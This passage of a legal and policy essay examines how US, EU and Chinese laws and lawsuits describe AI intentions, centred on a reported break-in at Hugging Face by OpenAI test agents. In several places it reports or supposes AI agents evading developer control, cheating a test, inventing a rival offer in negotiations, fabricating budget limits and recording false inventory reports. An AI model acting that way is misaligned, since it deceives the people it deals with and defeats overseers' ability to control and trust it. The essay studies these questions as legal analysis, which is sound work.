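The first version also contained a test of behaviour, which would have required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendment replaced this with California's wording about deceptive techniques. The earlier test would have been easier to apply, because an investigator could compare the request with what the model did, but it was very broad. The quoted wording covers a coding agent that installs a package nobody mentioned, and only the condition about increased risk would have kept such cases out of the reports.

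Both versions compare the model with a human criminal. The first referred to conduct that, in a human, would be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". The second, like SB 53, names murder, assault, extortion and theft, and lists cyberattacks separately without comparing the model to a human.

Those crimes depend on a state of mind as well as on conduct, which complicates the comparison. For example, an agent might move money out of a stranger's account. A person who did this by misreading an account number would not be a thief, but one who forged an authorisation probably would be. An investigator could tell these two cases apart from the records alone, because the forgery is itself part of the conduct. When the records are ambiguous, the investigator has to ask what the agent thought it was doing, or imagine a human with some state of mind that the statute does not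 specify.

The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has happened or know enough to form a reasonable belief that it has. The act therefore attributes a belief to the developer as well as deception to the model. Because a reasonable belief is enough to start the 72 hours, it is harder for a company to delay a report by arguing about whether its model really deceived anyone.

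New York's amended RAISE Act leaves open an argument that California's AB 316 forbids in civil suits. The act preserves a developer's right to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm, and a company might try to name its model's behaviour as such a factor. This would be of little use against the act's own penalties, which don't depend on who caused the harm. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when a developer fails to publish or report what it should, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework.

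The amendment also dropped a rule that barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The first version had set maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million. The amended law thus placed lighter obligations on developers and described the model in more mental terms. Both changes came from the same negotiation, but the text gives no evidence that one led to the other. New York could have kept the ban on unreasonable risk and still adopted the wording about deception.

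Illinois has followed the same pattern. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, draws heavily on both earlier laws and takes effect on the same day as New York's. Illinois is the first state to require developers to obtain independent safety audits of their frontier models. Even before Illinois acted, the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* described the California and New York laws as beginning to work as a national standard. But Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

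### Propensities and precursors

The EU's rules for general-purpose models use more mental vocabulary than its product liability law. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out a way to meet these duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

The code's chapter on safety and security lists "model propensities" for providers to consider when they look for sources of risk. These propensities include power-seeking, resisting changes to goals, colluding with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. The list also includes discriminatory bias and unreliable performance, which can be described without the intentional stance.

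A propensity is a tendency, so a provider can measure it by running a model many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. The regulator asks whether the provider looked for the tendency competently and acted on what it found. A provider that believes its models have no goals could still satisfy the code, as long as it tested for the behaviour that other people call goal-pursuing.

The code also separates the harm from its possible causes. It describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which an engineer can check by trying to do those things. It then names deception and power-seeking as ways this might happen. This is better than SB 53's approach, which includes a psychological term in the definition of an incident.

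Definitions would matter more if a law prohibited systems for their traits. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Congress has not passed it. The magazine *Reason* argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists.

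Under a reporting law, a developer who is unsure whether a model deceived anyone can file a report and let the state decide. Under a ban, the developer has to judge whether a system has a forbidden trait before anything has gone wrong, and a mistake could be a crime. A prosecutor would have to prove the trait itself. A ban that describes the trait in mental terms would therefore need a test with a stated method and threshold, so that two laboratories examining the same system would reach the same answer.

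### Could tests of behaviour replace the mental words?

For most of these terms, one could write a test that refers only to what a model does. The tests below are illustrations, and none appears in a statute.

| Mental wording | A possible test of behaviour | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| "Deceptive techniques" (California, New York) | The model's reports differ from the logs of its actions, and differ more often when its instructions mention monitoring. | Honest mistakes mostly drop out, but so does a model that falsifies its reports at a constant rate. |
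| "Evading the control" of the developer (California, New York) | The model keeps running, or keeps using a system, after the developer has withdrawn permission. | A stop button that fails because of a wiring fault would count. |
| Conduct that would be theft if a human did it (California, New York) | The model transfers money or property without the owner's authorisation. | An innocent error with an account number would count. |
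| Power-seeking (EU code) | Over a set of tasks, the model obtains more access than the tasks need. | An agent that requests too many permissions out of habit would count. |

The replacements are easier to prove, and most of them cover more cases. That breadth may be acceptable for a duty to report, where a false alarm means some paperwork for a developer, but it would be harsh for a crime or a large penalty.

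Mental words, unlike a list of behaviours, cover methods that nobody has thought of yet. A legislator listing forbidden conduct in early 2026 would hardly have included writing messages in folder names on a package server, but "evading the control of its developer" could cover it. The intentional stance is useful for prediction for the same reason, since one short description covers many possible behaviours. The drawback is that companies and regulators can disagree about borderline cases, and the company usually has most of the evidence.

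A regulator could combine the two by keeping the general term in the statute and publishing specific tests, where failing a test counts as meeting the term. A failed test would then trigger a report without any need to argue about what the model wanted, and the general term could still cover unfamiliar methods. New York has created an office to implement its act, and that office would be well placed to draft such tests if the act gives it enough rulemaking power.

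### Chatbots designed to seem human

Some recent laws regulate products because those products encourage users to take the intentional stance. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also repeat this disclosure and suggest a break at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

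A user who suffers an injury because an operator broke these rules can sue for damages. The evidence concerns what a reasonable person would have thought and what the operator displayed, and nobody has to prove anything about the chatbot's beliefs. The only mental-sounding test the law applies to the chatbot is whether it would mislead someone, which depends on its effect on people.

China's rules for a similar class of products took effect on 15 July 2026, according to a caption in *The dangerous illusion that AI understands, thinks and cares* (Lim, 2026). The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services that simulate human personality, ways of thinking and communication styles, and that interact with users emotionally. It required providers to remind users that they were talking to an AI and to prompt them to pause after two hours of continuous use.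 It also barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or make them dependent.

Lim, who teaches business law at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, considers deception the main ethical concern about human-like AI and fears for the lives of vulnerable users. But a notice that a chatbot isn't human corrects only the mistaken belief that it is. A lonely user may accept that a companion is software and still be convinced that it loves him, just as people take the intentional stance towards Dennett's mouse while knowing it isn't human.

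The draft Chinese rule about design goals went further than a notice because it applied to the company's reasons for building the product. Enforcing such a rule would require proof of what people at the company intended, drawn from internal messages, engagement targets and the features managers chose to reward.

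## Who gains and who loses when a stance becomes law?

An executive who wants to keep the company's internal messages private has a reason to prefer an inquiry into what the model intended. Salvaggio writes that AI companies benefit in two ways when they present a model as if no decisions lay behind it. Accountability moves from the machine's design to the machine itself, and the duty to limit AI systems moves to federal rules that focus on the product rather than the company. He adds that chief executives now publicly demand interventions that their companies earlier lobbied against.

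Nguyen and colleagues describe how the first benefit might work in an investigation. Officials who ask why a model behaved as it did risk framing the incident as the company prefers, as novel and unanticipated. It is hard to blame a company for failing to prevent what nobody could anticipate, so this framing helps the company even if no official believes that a machine can be guilty. Their advice to begin with the company's own conduct applies to many open inquiries into the Hugging Face break-in, including those of a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They also point out that nearly everything known about the break-in comes from four sources. OpenAI wrote one, its researchers presented another at a security conference, and METR depended on OpenAI for access when it wrote the third. Only the fourth, from Hugging Face, neither came from OpenAI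 nor depended on it for access.

### From "the model intended it" to "the company is not liable"

The defence that Salvaggio and the Princeton team fear has three steps:

1. The model did harm in pursuit of an aim that nobody at the company had given it.
2. Harm done in pursuit of such an aim is the model's act and not the company's.
3. The company is therefore not liable.

The first step nearly holds for OpenAI's agents, since nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. The second step is much weaker, because courts often treat harm as one party's act and still make another party pay for it. For example, a delivery firm can be liable when its driver speeds for his own reasons, such as to finish a shift early.

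A California case about a radio contest is closer to what happens in training. In 1970 a Los Angeles station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving from place to place. Two teenagers chased him in separate cars at up to 80 miles an hour and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. Nobody had told the teenagers to speed, but the station had rewarded whoever arrived first, and the court thought it should have foreseen how young drivers would respond. The teenagers' wish for the prize made the crash foreseeable, so it did not excuse the station.

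A superseding cause is a later event that cuts off an earlier wrongdoer's liability. Even in California, where a developer cannot use its AI's autonomy as a defense, it can argue that its agents' conduct was too extraordinary to expect. Describing a model as having aims tends to weaken that argument. If a developer has told the public that its models pursue tasks past the limits set for them, it will have trouble claiming that it didn't expect this.

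Judge Learned Hand put the test for carelessness into algebra in 1947. On his formula, a defendant should have taken a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that stopping a test for a week would cost a developer $200,000 and that a break-in would cost outsiders $10 million. If the chance of a break-in is 1%, the expected loss is $100,000 and the developer may carry on. If its own studies of what its models try to do raise the chance to 5%, the expected loss is $500,000 and it should stop. Courts rarely have figures this neat, but evidence about a model's aims can raise P, and a higher P makes it harder to justify continuing.

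### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal). In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his office dismisses press accounts of a "rogue" AI as science fiction and blames OpenAI's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight.

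A paragraph later, Bonta's lawyers take the intentional stance themselves. They allege that OpenAI is well aware that its models can often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions to complete their assigned tasks". They need this claim to help show what the company knew, which can matter a great deal in a nuisance case. When Californian cities and counties sued paint makers over lead, an appeal court held in 2017 that the makers were liable only if they had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use in homes.

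Bonta's lawyers write that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This may be the state's best evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk. Many of these episodes may have been far milder than the Hugging Face break-in, so the count is a poor measure of damage, but any that happened before July would make it harder for OpenAI to call the break-in a surprise.

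OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address "misaligned model activity". According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), he also objected that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". The phrase "misaligned model activity" fits Salvaggio's complaint because it mentions a model and no managers. But Pusateri did not argue that the model was responsible instead of OpenAI. He argued that OpenAI's problems were normal for the industry, and a company could say the same about any dangerous product.

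That argument has limits. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand wrote that a whole industry might be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Also, if every major AI company has identified the problem, none of them can easily call it unforeseeable.

Lawyers on either side can use most descriptions of a model:

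| Description | How a developer could use it | How an injured party could use it |
|---|---|---|
| The model pursues its task past the limits it was given. | Nobody ordered the attack. | The developer knew this and still ran the test. |
| Every major AI company has the same problem. | This developer was no more careless than its rivals. | The developer had ample warning from others. |
| Nobody can predict what the model will do. | Nobody could have foreseen this harm. | The developer should have contained what it could not predict. |
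| The model is only a tool. | Whoever used it is to blame. | Whoever made it chose how it works. |

Nguyen and colleagues worry most about the developer's use of the third description. The answer in the last column is strong when the developer had an easy precaution available, such as stopping the tests in OpenAI's case. It would be weaker if the only effective precaution were to not build the model.

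OpenAI's conduct since the break-in also complicates the claim that companies welcome questions about their models. Bonta's lawyers allege that it refused to give them detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. They say it answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The missing records would presumably describe both what the agents did and how managers responded. If inquiries into model behaviour only helped OpenAI's defence, one might expect it to hand over the records of what the agents did freely. It may have feared what those records would show, or its lawyers may just have been cautious.

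### The suit that quotes the companies' warnings

Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking the same court to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups rely on documented cyberattacks by AI systems and on the companies' acknowledgements that the technology could one day destroy humanity. The plaintiffs write that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products as inevitable.

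Swenson cites warnings from AI leaders. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". Opponents of AI companies have put talk of uncontrollable machines in a complaint, which suggests that such talk doesn't reliably protect the companies.

The suit may still fail. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs ask the court to treat even the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as an unlawful business practice, along with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. A forecast about humanity is weak evidence that a particular company broke a particular law, and is much less specific than an internal alert about agents on a package server. The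 groups also have to show that they lost money or property, which California voters have required of private plaintiffs under this law since 2004. They say the danger forced them to divert resources from other work, an argument the state's Supreme Court accepted from a doctors' association in 2023.

If a company expects its warnings to be used against it in court, it may stop giving them, and the public would then know less. American courts have a rule for a similar problem with repairs. They generally do not let a plaintiff prove carelessness by showing that the defendant fixed something after an accident, partly so that defendants are not afraid to fix things. No general rule of this kind protects warnings given before an accident. A law requiring companies to publish risk assessments would reduce the problem, because silence would then be an offence.

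Some critics infer that AI companies describe their models as frightening agents because it makes the product sound powerful. They may be right about some executives, but this kind of talk also has documented drawbacks for the companies. The nonprofits sued, and Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year, amid fears about AI safety. An executive who talked this way purely for profit would have to expect the publicity to outweigh both.

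### Moving the rules to Washington

There is good evidence that AI companies have wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to regulate them. In a 2024 letter to Senator Wiener opposing California's SB 1047, OpenAI argued that frontier AI safety was a federal matter. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws. Altman's testimony to Congress fits Salvaggio's remark about executives who ask for rules and then resist them. In 2023 he proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

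Other companies and other moments fit this pattern less well. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, and a month after the break-in, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen that law. OpenAI's reason is not on record. It may have changed its mind, or wanted to look cooperative while several attorneys general were investigating it.

The wish for federal rules also doesn't depend on how anyone describes a model. A company that sold spreadsheets would rather follow one law than fifty. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* describes pressure from industry and some Republican lawmakers for California to defer to federal authorities. California Attorney General Bonta warned against giving Congress sole authority, because it had been deadlocked on data protection and AI. In *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*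 (2025), his office announced that he and 23 other attorneys general had objected when the Federal Communications Commission explored overriding state AI laws. That dispute was about which government has power, and either side could have won it without attributing desires to a model.

Whether federal rules would help the companies depends on who writes them. President Trump has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves, as Swenson notes, but Democrats won back control of Congress in November 2026 and stress the need to regulate. Federal law could place duties on companies as easily as on products. Salvaggio's argument is stronger if Congress replaces state duties with a list of traits that a model must not have, because a company's budgets, deadlines and ignored alerts might then fall outside the law.

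### Who gains when the law asks about design?

People harmed by a chatbot probably gain most, because they can point to a product's features and the people who chose them without proving anything about a machine's mind. In NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, Matthew Platkin, a lawyer and former attorney general of New Jersey, explains a suit on behalf of a college employee who first used ChatGPT for databases and advertising copy. He wants to hold OpenAI accountable for the "clear and knowing designs" it put into its products. Platkin also filed the nonprofits' suit against the five AI companies, in which he argues from the fear of losing control of AI rather than from ordinary product design.

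Consumer agencies gain for the same reason, since they already have laws about unsafe products and misleading claims. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, quotes Bonta's lawyers, who write in his complaint that OpenAI's technology may be new but California's prohibitions on harming and deceiving the public are not. In its own complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs calls ChatGPT a tool that "feigns human compassion" to collect children's data. Describing a tool as feigning compassion mixes the two stances, but the department blames the company for its misrepresentations and its careless launch of the product.

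Agencies that focus on the company can still get the facts wrong. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states are demanding answers about the break-in, and says that OpenAI released an experimental model in July 2026. But most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had kept for research. The error matters because releasing a dangerous product and losing control of a private test are different failures with different remedies.

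Opponents of new AI laws can also use California's argument, by asking why legislators should write more laws if existing ones already cover AI companies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has urged lawmakers to enforce existing law against harmful uses instead of regulating how companies develop models. The computer scientist Andrew Ng opposed SB 1047 on similar grounds, arguing that the law should regulate applications. He compared AI to an electric motor, which someone can put in a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Both have investments in AI, which is a reason to check their argument but doesn't make it wrong.

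The comparison with a motor works for much of what people do with chatbots, but it works badly for the Hugging Face break-in. Somebody has to fit a motor to a bomb, whereas nobody gave the agents Hugging Face as a target. Old law also acts mostly after somebody has been hurt. A court can order OpenAI to make its testing safe only after someone brings a case, and the reporting duties in SB 53 exist partly so that officials hear of trouble earlier. Bonta has not concluded that old law is enough, and he is suing under it while defending the states' power to pass new laws.

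AI companies gain from the design stance when they can present a model as a neutral tool. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the decisions that shaped how ChatGPT answered their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed suicide with it for months before killing himself. In November, OpenAI answered that Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. It relied on the product's stated purpose, pointing to terms of use that forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and require minors to have a parent's consent.

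Like blaming the machine, the neutral-tool defence shifts fault away from the developer, but it puts the fault on the user, who may be a child or may have died. Product law limits this defence by expecting manufacturers to guard against misuse they can reasonably foresee, such as people standing on chairs. If a developer's terms forbid a particular use, they are also evidence that the developer expected some people to try it.

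OpenAI blamed misuse in the Raine case and spoke of misaligned model activity after the break-in at Hugging Face. A critic could call this opportunism, although Adam Raine was a user and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no outside user to blame. Still, the comparison shows that a company has no permanent interest in either stance. Its lawyers can choose the description that suits the case, and a law that adopted one stance would remove only some of their choices.

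### Who loses?

Researchers who warn about the goals of AI models would lose influence if officials treated every such warning as a confusion about machines. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote in the AI Safety Newsletter (*AISN #78*) that the models had escaped containment "to try to cheat on a test". A consumer agency could win its case against OpenAI without mentioning that motive, and would then have no particular reason to ask whether the same models would look for another way to cheat in a better sandbox. California avoided this by quoting a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about an irreversible loss of control.

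These researchers have interests too. METR publicly recommends inquiries into agents' motives and carries out such inquiries itself, but we can only guess whether it wants more work or influence. OpenAI's motive for dismissing three safety researchers in October 2026 is just as uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues find it telling that the three had raised alarms about internal processes. OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns.

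The public loses if a regulator checks only what a system is supposed to do. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to manage its stock of medicines, and an inspector tests whether it orders, stores and reports correctly. If training has rewarded tidy reports, the agent may record expired medicines as destroyed when they are still on the shelf. An inspector who asked what the agent would do to keep its reports tidy would think to test for this, but one who only worked through the list of intended functions might not, leaving patients at risk of being given expired medicines.

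But describing agents as independent attackers can also pass costs to the public. Nguyen and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers told the security conference to expect malicious groups to deploy "agent collectives" soon. The researchers advised defenders to work harder than their adversaries at finding weaknesses in their own systems. This is sensible advice about criminals, but coming from the developer whose own agents had just broken into another company, it could make its failure to contain them sound like a general hazard of the internet. Bonta's lawyers write that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

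AI systems could lose only if some of them have moral status, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. Nobody has established that any do. If one did, a law that classed every AI as a tool would leave nobody entitled to act on its behalf, and new evidence about its welfare would have no legal use. The intentional stance would not protect it either, because a court could predict a system's behavior from its aims without owing it anything. Accepting moral status too early could harm people instead. For example, a developer could cite its model's welfare to resist an order to delete the model, though this is not a documented tactic.

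An investigator cannot determine what caused the break-in from these gains and losses. After a house fire, the insurer may save money if the owner set it, and the owner will collect if the wiring was faulty. Their interests are a good reason to have somebody independent examine the ruins, but that person needs evidence such as traces of petrol or a melted cable to establish how the fire began. OpenAI may benefit if people believe its agents were trying to fool a scorer, and California's case is stronger if people believe managers ignored alerts. Both beliefs can be true, regardless of which side they help.

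## Can the law speak of an AI's intentions and still hold people responsible?

Some legal claims depend on proof of intent, and an AI agent can do harm that no person intended. Suppose a furniture maker tells an agent to buy oak as cheaply as it can. The agent tells a sawmill that a competitor has offered the same oak for $90 a unit. No such offer exists, and nobody told the agent to invent one. The sawmill cuts its price from $100 to $92 on 5,000 units and loses $40,000.

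If a human buyer had written that message, the sawmill might well win a claim for fraud. In 1952 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had raised the rent by inventing a better offer. But the claimant normally has to show that whoever made the statement knew it was false or did not care whether it was true, and meant the claimant to rely on it. The furniture maker's staff never saw the message, and nobody can sue the agent that wrote it.

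The sawmill may have an easier remedy if it finds out early. American courts usually let a party cancel a contract that it agreed to because of an important false statement, even an honest one, but cancelling is little help once the oak has been made into tables.

### How courts ascribe intent without inspecting minds

In December 1952, A. H. Zehmer wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he and his wife would sell their farm to W. O. Lucy for $50,000, and they both signed it. Zehmer later said he had been drinking and was joking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Virginia's highest court made the couple sell because Lucy had reasonably taken the offer seriously. Zehmer's words and conduct had expressed an intention to sell, whatever he privately intended.

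American statutes on electronic commerce extend this approach to software. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes Connecticut's version, under which electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions. The furniture maker therefore could not get out of buying the oak by saying that nobody had read the agent's messages.

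Companies have no minds, but they can commit crimes that require intent. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the New York Central railroad for paying illegal rebates, treating the purposes of the managers who paid them as the company's own. Some courts have also added together what several employees knew, so that a company can be held to know something that no single employee fully knew.

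The rule that can make a delivery firm liable for harm caused by its speeding driver also covers lies that employees tell in negotiations they have authority to conduct, even if the employer did not know about the lies. An employee who lies to get a better price is still doing the job. The rule does not cover acts outside the scope of the job, and in 1995 California's Supreme Court held for that reason that a hospital was not liable when a technician sexually assaulted a patient.

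A court would have to extend this rule to the purchasing agent by analogy, because a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, according to the American Law Institute's standard summary of agency law, published in 2006. The summary treats a program as only an instrument of whoever uses it.

Intent may be a legal fiction in these examples, but in other cases a person's actual state of mind matters. Joseph Morissette, who collected scrap metal, took rusting bomb casings from an Air Force range and said he thought the government had abandoned them. In 1952 the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury decide whether he intended to steal. Jurors could infer his intent from his conduct, but only as evidence of what he had actually believed. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, by contrast, Zehmer's actual beliefs did not matter. For this reason, proposals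 to ascribe intent to AI are easier to defend in contract law than in criminal law.

### Risky agents without intentions

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the view that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do. They worry that a company could therefore avoid liability for wrongs that require intent by giving the work to software. They propose judging the people who design, train and use the program by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care. They argue that, in general, nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

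Ayres and Balkin also explain why courts sometimes look for a person's actual state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors in cases about online threats to show that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening the words were. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet for fear of misjudging what the law allows. A program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear of a trial, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend this protection to it.

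The people behind the program can still fear a trial. A developer that expects defamation suits might make its model refuse to discuss politicians at all, and users would lose accurate information along with the false. Ayres and Balkin reply to a related objection, that listeners have rights too, by pointing out that courts do not excuse a malicious lie because somebody wanted to hear it. That answers the objection for lies, but not for true statements that a cautious developer blocks. Their standard of reasonable care can take this concern into account, since a court can decide that a filter would have blocked too much.

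Suppose a chatbot produces a list of crimes and falsely says a real person committed them. Ayres and Balkin would compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because a journalist researches a subject and a language model only generates text. The chatbot's designers would have to choose training material carefully, test and filter the output, fix new problems and warn users. A user would have to take reasonable steps to check the list before publishing it.

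Despite their title, Ayres and Balkin say that courts should, where necessary, presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Gervais and Nay cite them as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that an AI cannot have intentions and that responsibility must always be traced to a human. But the two proposals have much in common, and differ mainly in how much they rely on the ascribed intention.

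### Functional intent

Gervais and Nay argue that courts should sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional and hold its human principals, the people or companies on whose behalf it acts, responsible for it. A court would ascribe this "functional intent" based on the system's conduct, for a particular legal purpose, without claiming that the system has an inner mind.

They separate three layers of legal questions. The status layer concerns whether the system is a legal person with rights, and they say it should not be. The attribution layer concerns whether a court should treat the system's conduct as intentional, and whose conduct it is in law. The governance layer covers arrangements such as regulation, insurance and compensation funds. A legislature could therefore require insurance for purchasing agents without deciding whether they have minds, and a court could treat an agent's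 lie as intentional without making the agent a legal person.

Gervais and Nay argue that courts can ascribe intent to a system without making it a person in all but name, because each ascription holds only for one legal purpose, gives the system no rights and leaves the principal responsible. They cite *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a federal appeals court treated an algorithm's recommendations as TikTok's own speech, so the company, not the algorithm, had to answer for them.

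To decide when to treat conduct as intentional, they would have courts consider five factors:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is, or how vulnerable the users are

Only the first two are evidence of purpose. A system does not act more purposefully because nobody can explain it, or because its users are children. The other three are better reasons for making a company pay, or for making it prove that it was not at fault. Gervais and Nay count all five towards intent, so a court could call conduct intentional mainly because the defendant ought to be liable. They accept that the same system might meet the threshold in a negligence or product liability case but not in a criminal one, and they consider this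 an advantage.

Gervais and Nay tested the first two factors in a pair of experiments. In one, an AI agent had to build a small web server with a login system while the researchers' software created problems, such as missing components, refused file permissions and corrupted settings. Over 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal and almost never just repeated a command that had failed. It succeeded most often when all the problems occurred together. Gervais and Nay suggest that small fixes were hopeless in those trials, so the agent tried something entirely new, such as another programming language.

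In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One had instructions to keep the cost down, keep the terms flexible and obtain the source code. The other had instructions to earn as much as possible, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. They always reached an agreement, typically in fewer than half the rounds allowed. They also made up budget limits and cost constraints without being told to.

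The purchasing agent's lie is therefore realistic, though the two cases differ slightly. People often understate how much they can afford to pay, and courts tend to tolerate this as part of bargaining. A made-up offer from a competitor is a more specific factual claim, and courts can more easily treat it as fraud.

The first experiment is weak evidence of purpose. The task gave the agent no competing goal, and an ordinary script that tries one installation method after another would not change its goal either. Unlike Orseau and colleagues in their work with the moving triangle, Gervais and Nay did not test their explanation against a simple rule. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. Gervais and Nay present this as a further sign of how autonomous such systems have become, but it also means an AI system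 helped judge how purposeful other AI agents looked.

In court, the negotiation results may matter more as a warning to companies. Gervais and Nay think machines cannot bear blame and don't want to punish them, so in criminal law they look to the decision to use the system. A person is reckless if they know of a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway, and published evidence that agents make things up in negotiations could help show that a company knew of the risk. A company that deliberately avoids testing its agent may be no better off, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

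### Scoring intention from 0 to 4

Gervais and Nay leave the weighing of factors to judges, usually after something has gone wrong. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want developers to measure similar qualities beforehand. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives a system a score from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- purpose (*P*), how far its behaviour serves a stable objective
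- foresight (*F*), how well it anticipates consequences
- volition (*V*), how much it does on its own initiative
- temporal commitment (*T*), how well it keeps to a plan over time and through interruptions
- coherence (*C*), how consistently its steps fit its ends

The overall score is the average,

FIT = (*P* + *F* + *V* + *T* + *C*) / 5.

A score below 1 puts the system at level 0, and scores of at least 1, 2, 3 and 3.6 put it at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. Ordinary monitoring is enough at low levels. At moderate levels, Chiappetta and Mahari recommend checkpoints where a person gives approval, restricted tools and detailed logs. At high levels, especially in fields such as medicine and finance, they add compulsory human approval for important actions, isolated environments and continuous testing.

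Suppose evaluators give the purchasing agent 4 for purpose, because everything it does is aimed at getting a lower price, and 3 for each of the other dimensions. Its score is 16/5, or 3.2, which puts it at level 3. The furniture maker might respond by erasing the agent's memory after each session. If that reduced its temporal commitment from 3 to 1, the score would fall to 14/5, or 2.8, and the agent would drop to level 2.

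Chiappetta and Mahari intend developers to make this kind of adjustment. They argue that intentionality in their sense depends on design choices such as memory, planning and tools, so a developer can choose how much of it to build. But an agent without long-term memory can still invent a rival offer in a single conversation. The furniture maker could conclude from a lower average score that the agent needed less supervision, when the chance of this lie had hardly changed. The separate scores are more useful, and Chiappetta and Mahari recommend safeguards for particular combinations of them, such as limiting long tasks for a system with high persistence and little foresight.

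Nobody has validated the test. Chiappetta and Mahari present it as a proposal with provisional thresholds, and researchers still have to test whether different evaluators would give a system the same scores. They also warn of gaming, in which a system shows intentional structure during an evaluation but not reliably afterwards. If a high score brought stricter oversight, companies would instead have an incentive to make their systems look passive during the test.

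### Electronic persons

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a different solution, which was to eventually give "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" the status of electronic persons, responsible for making good any damage they caused. The sawmill would then have a claim against the agent itself.

More than 150 experts signed an open letter against legal personhood for robots in 2018. One of them, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, called personhood a way for manufacturers to avoid responsibility. A manufacturer could put a small sum in a robot's name and tell anyone the robot injured to collect from the robot. Gervais and Nay also fear that personhood would shift blame away from the people who still have meaningful control.

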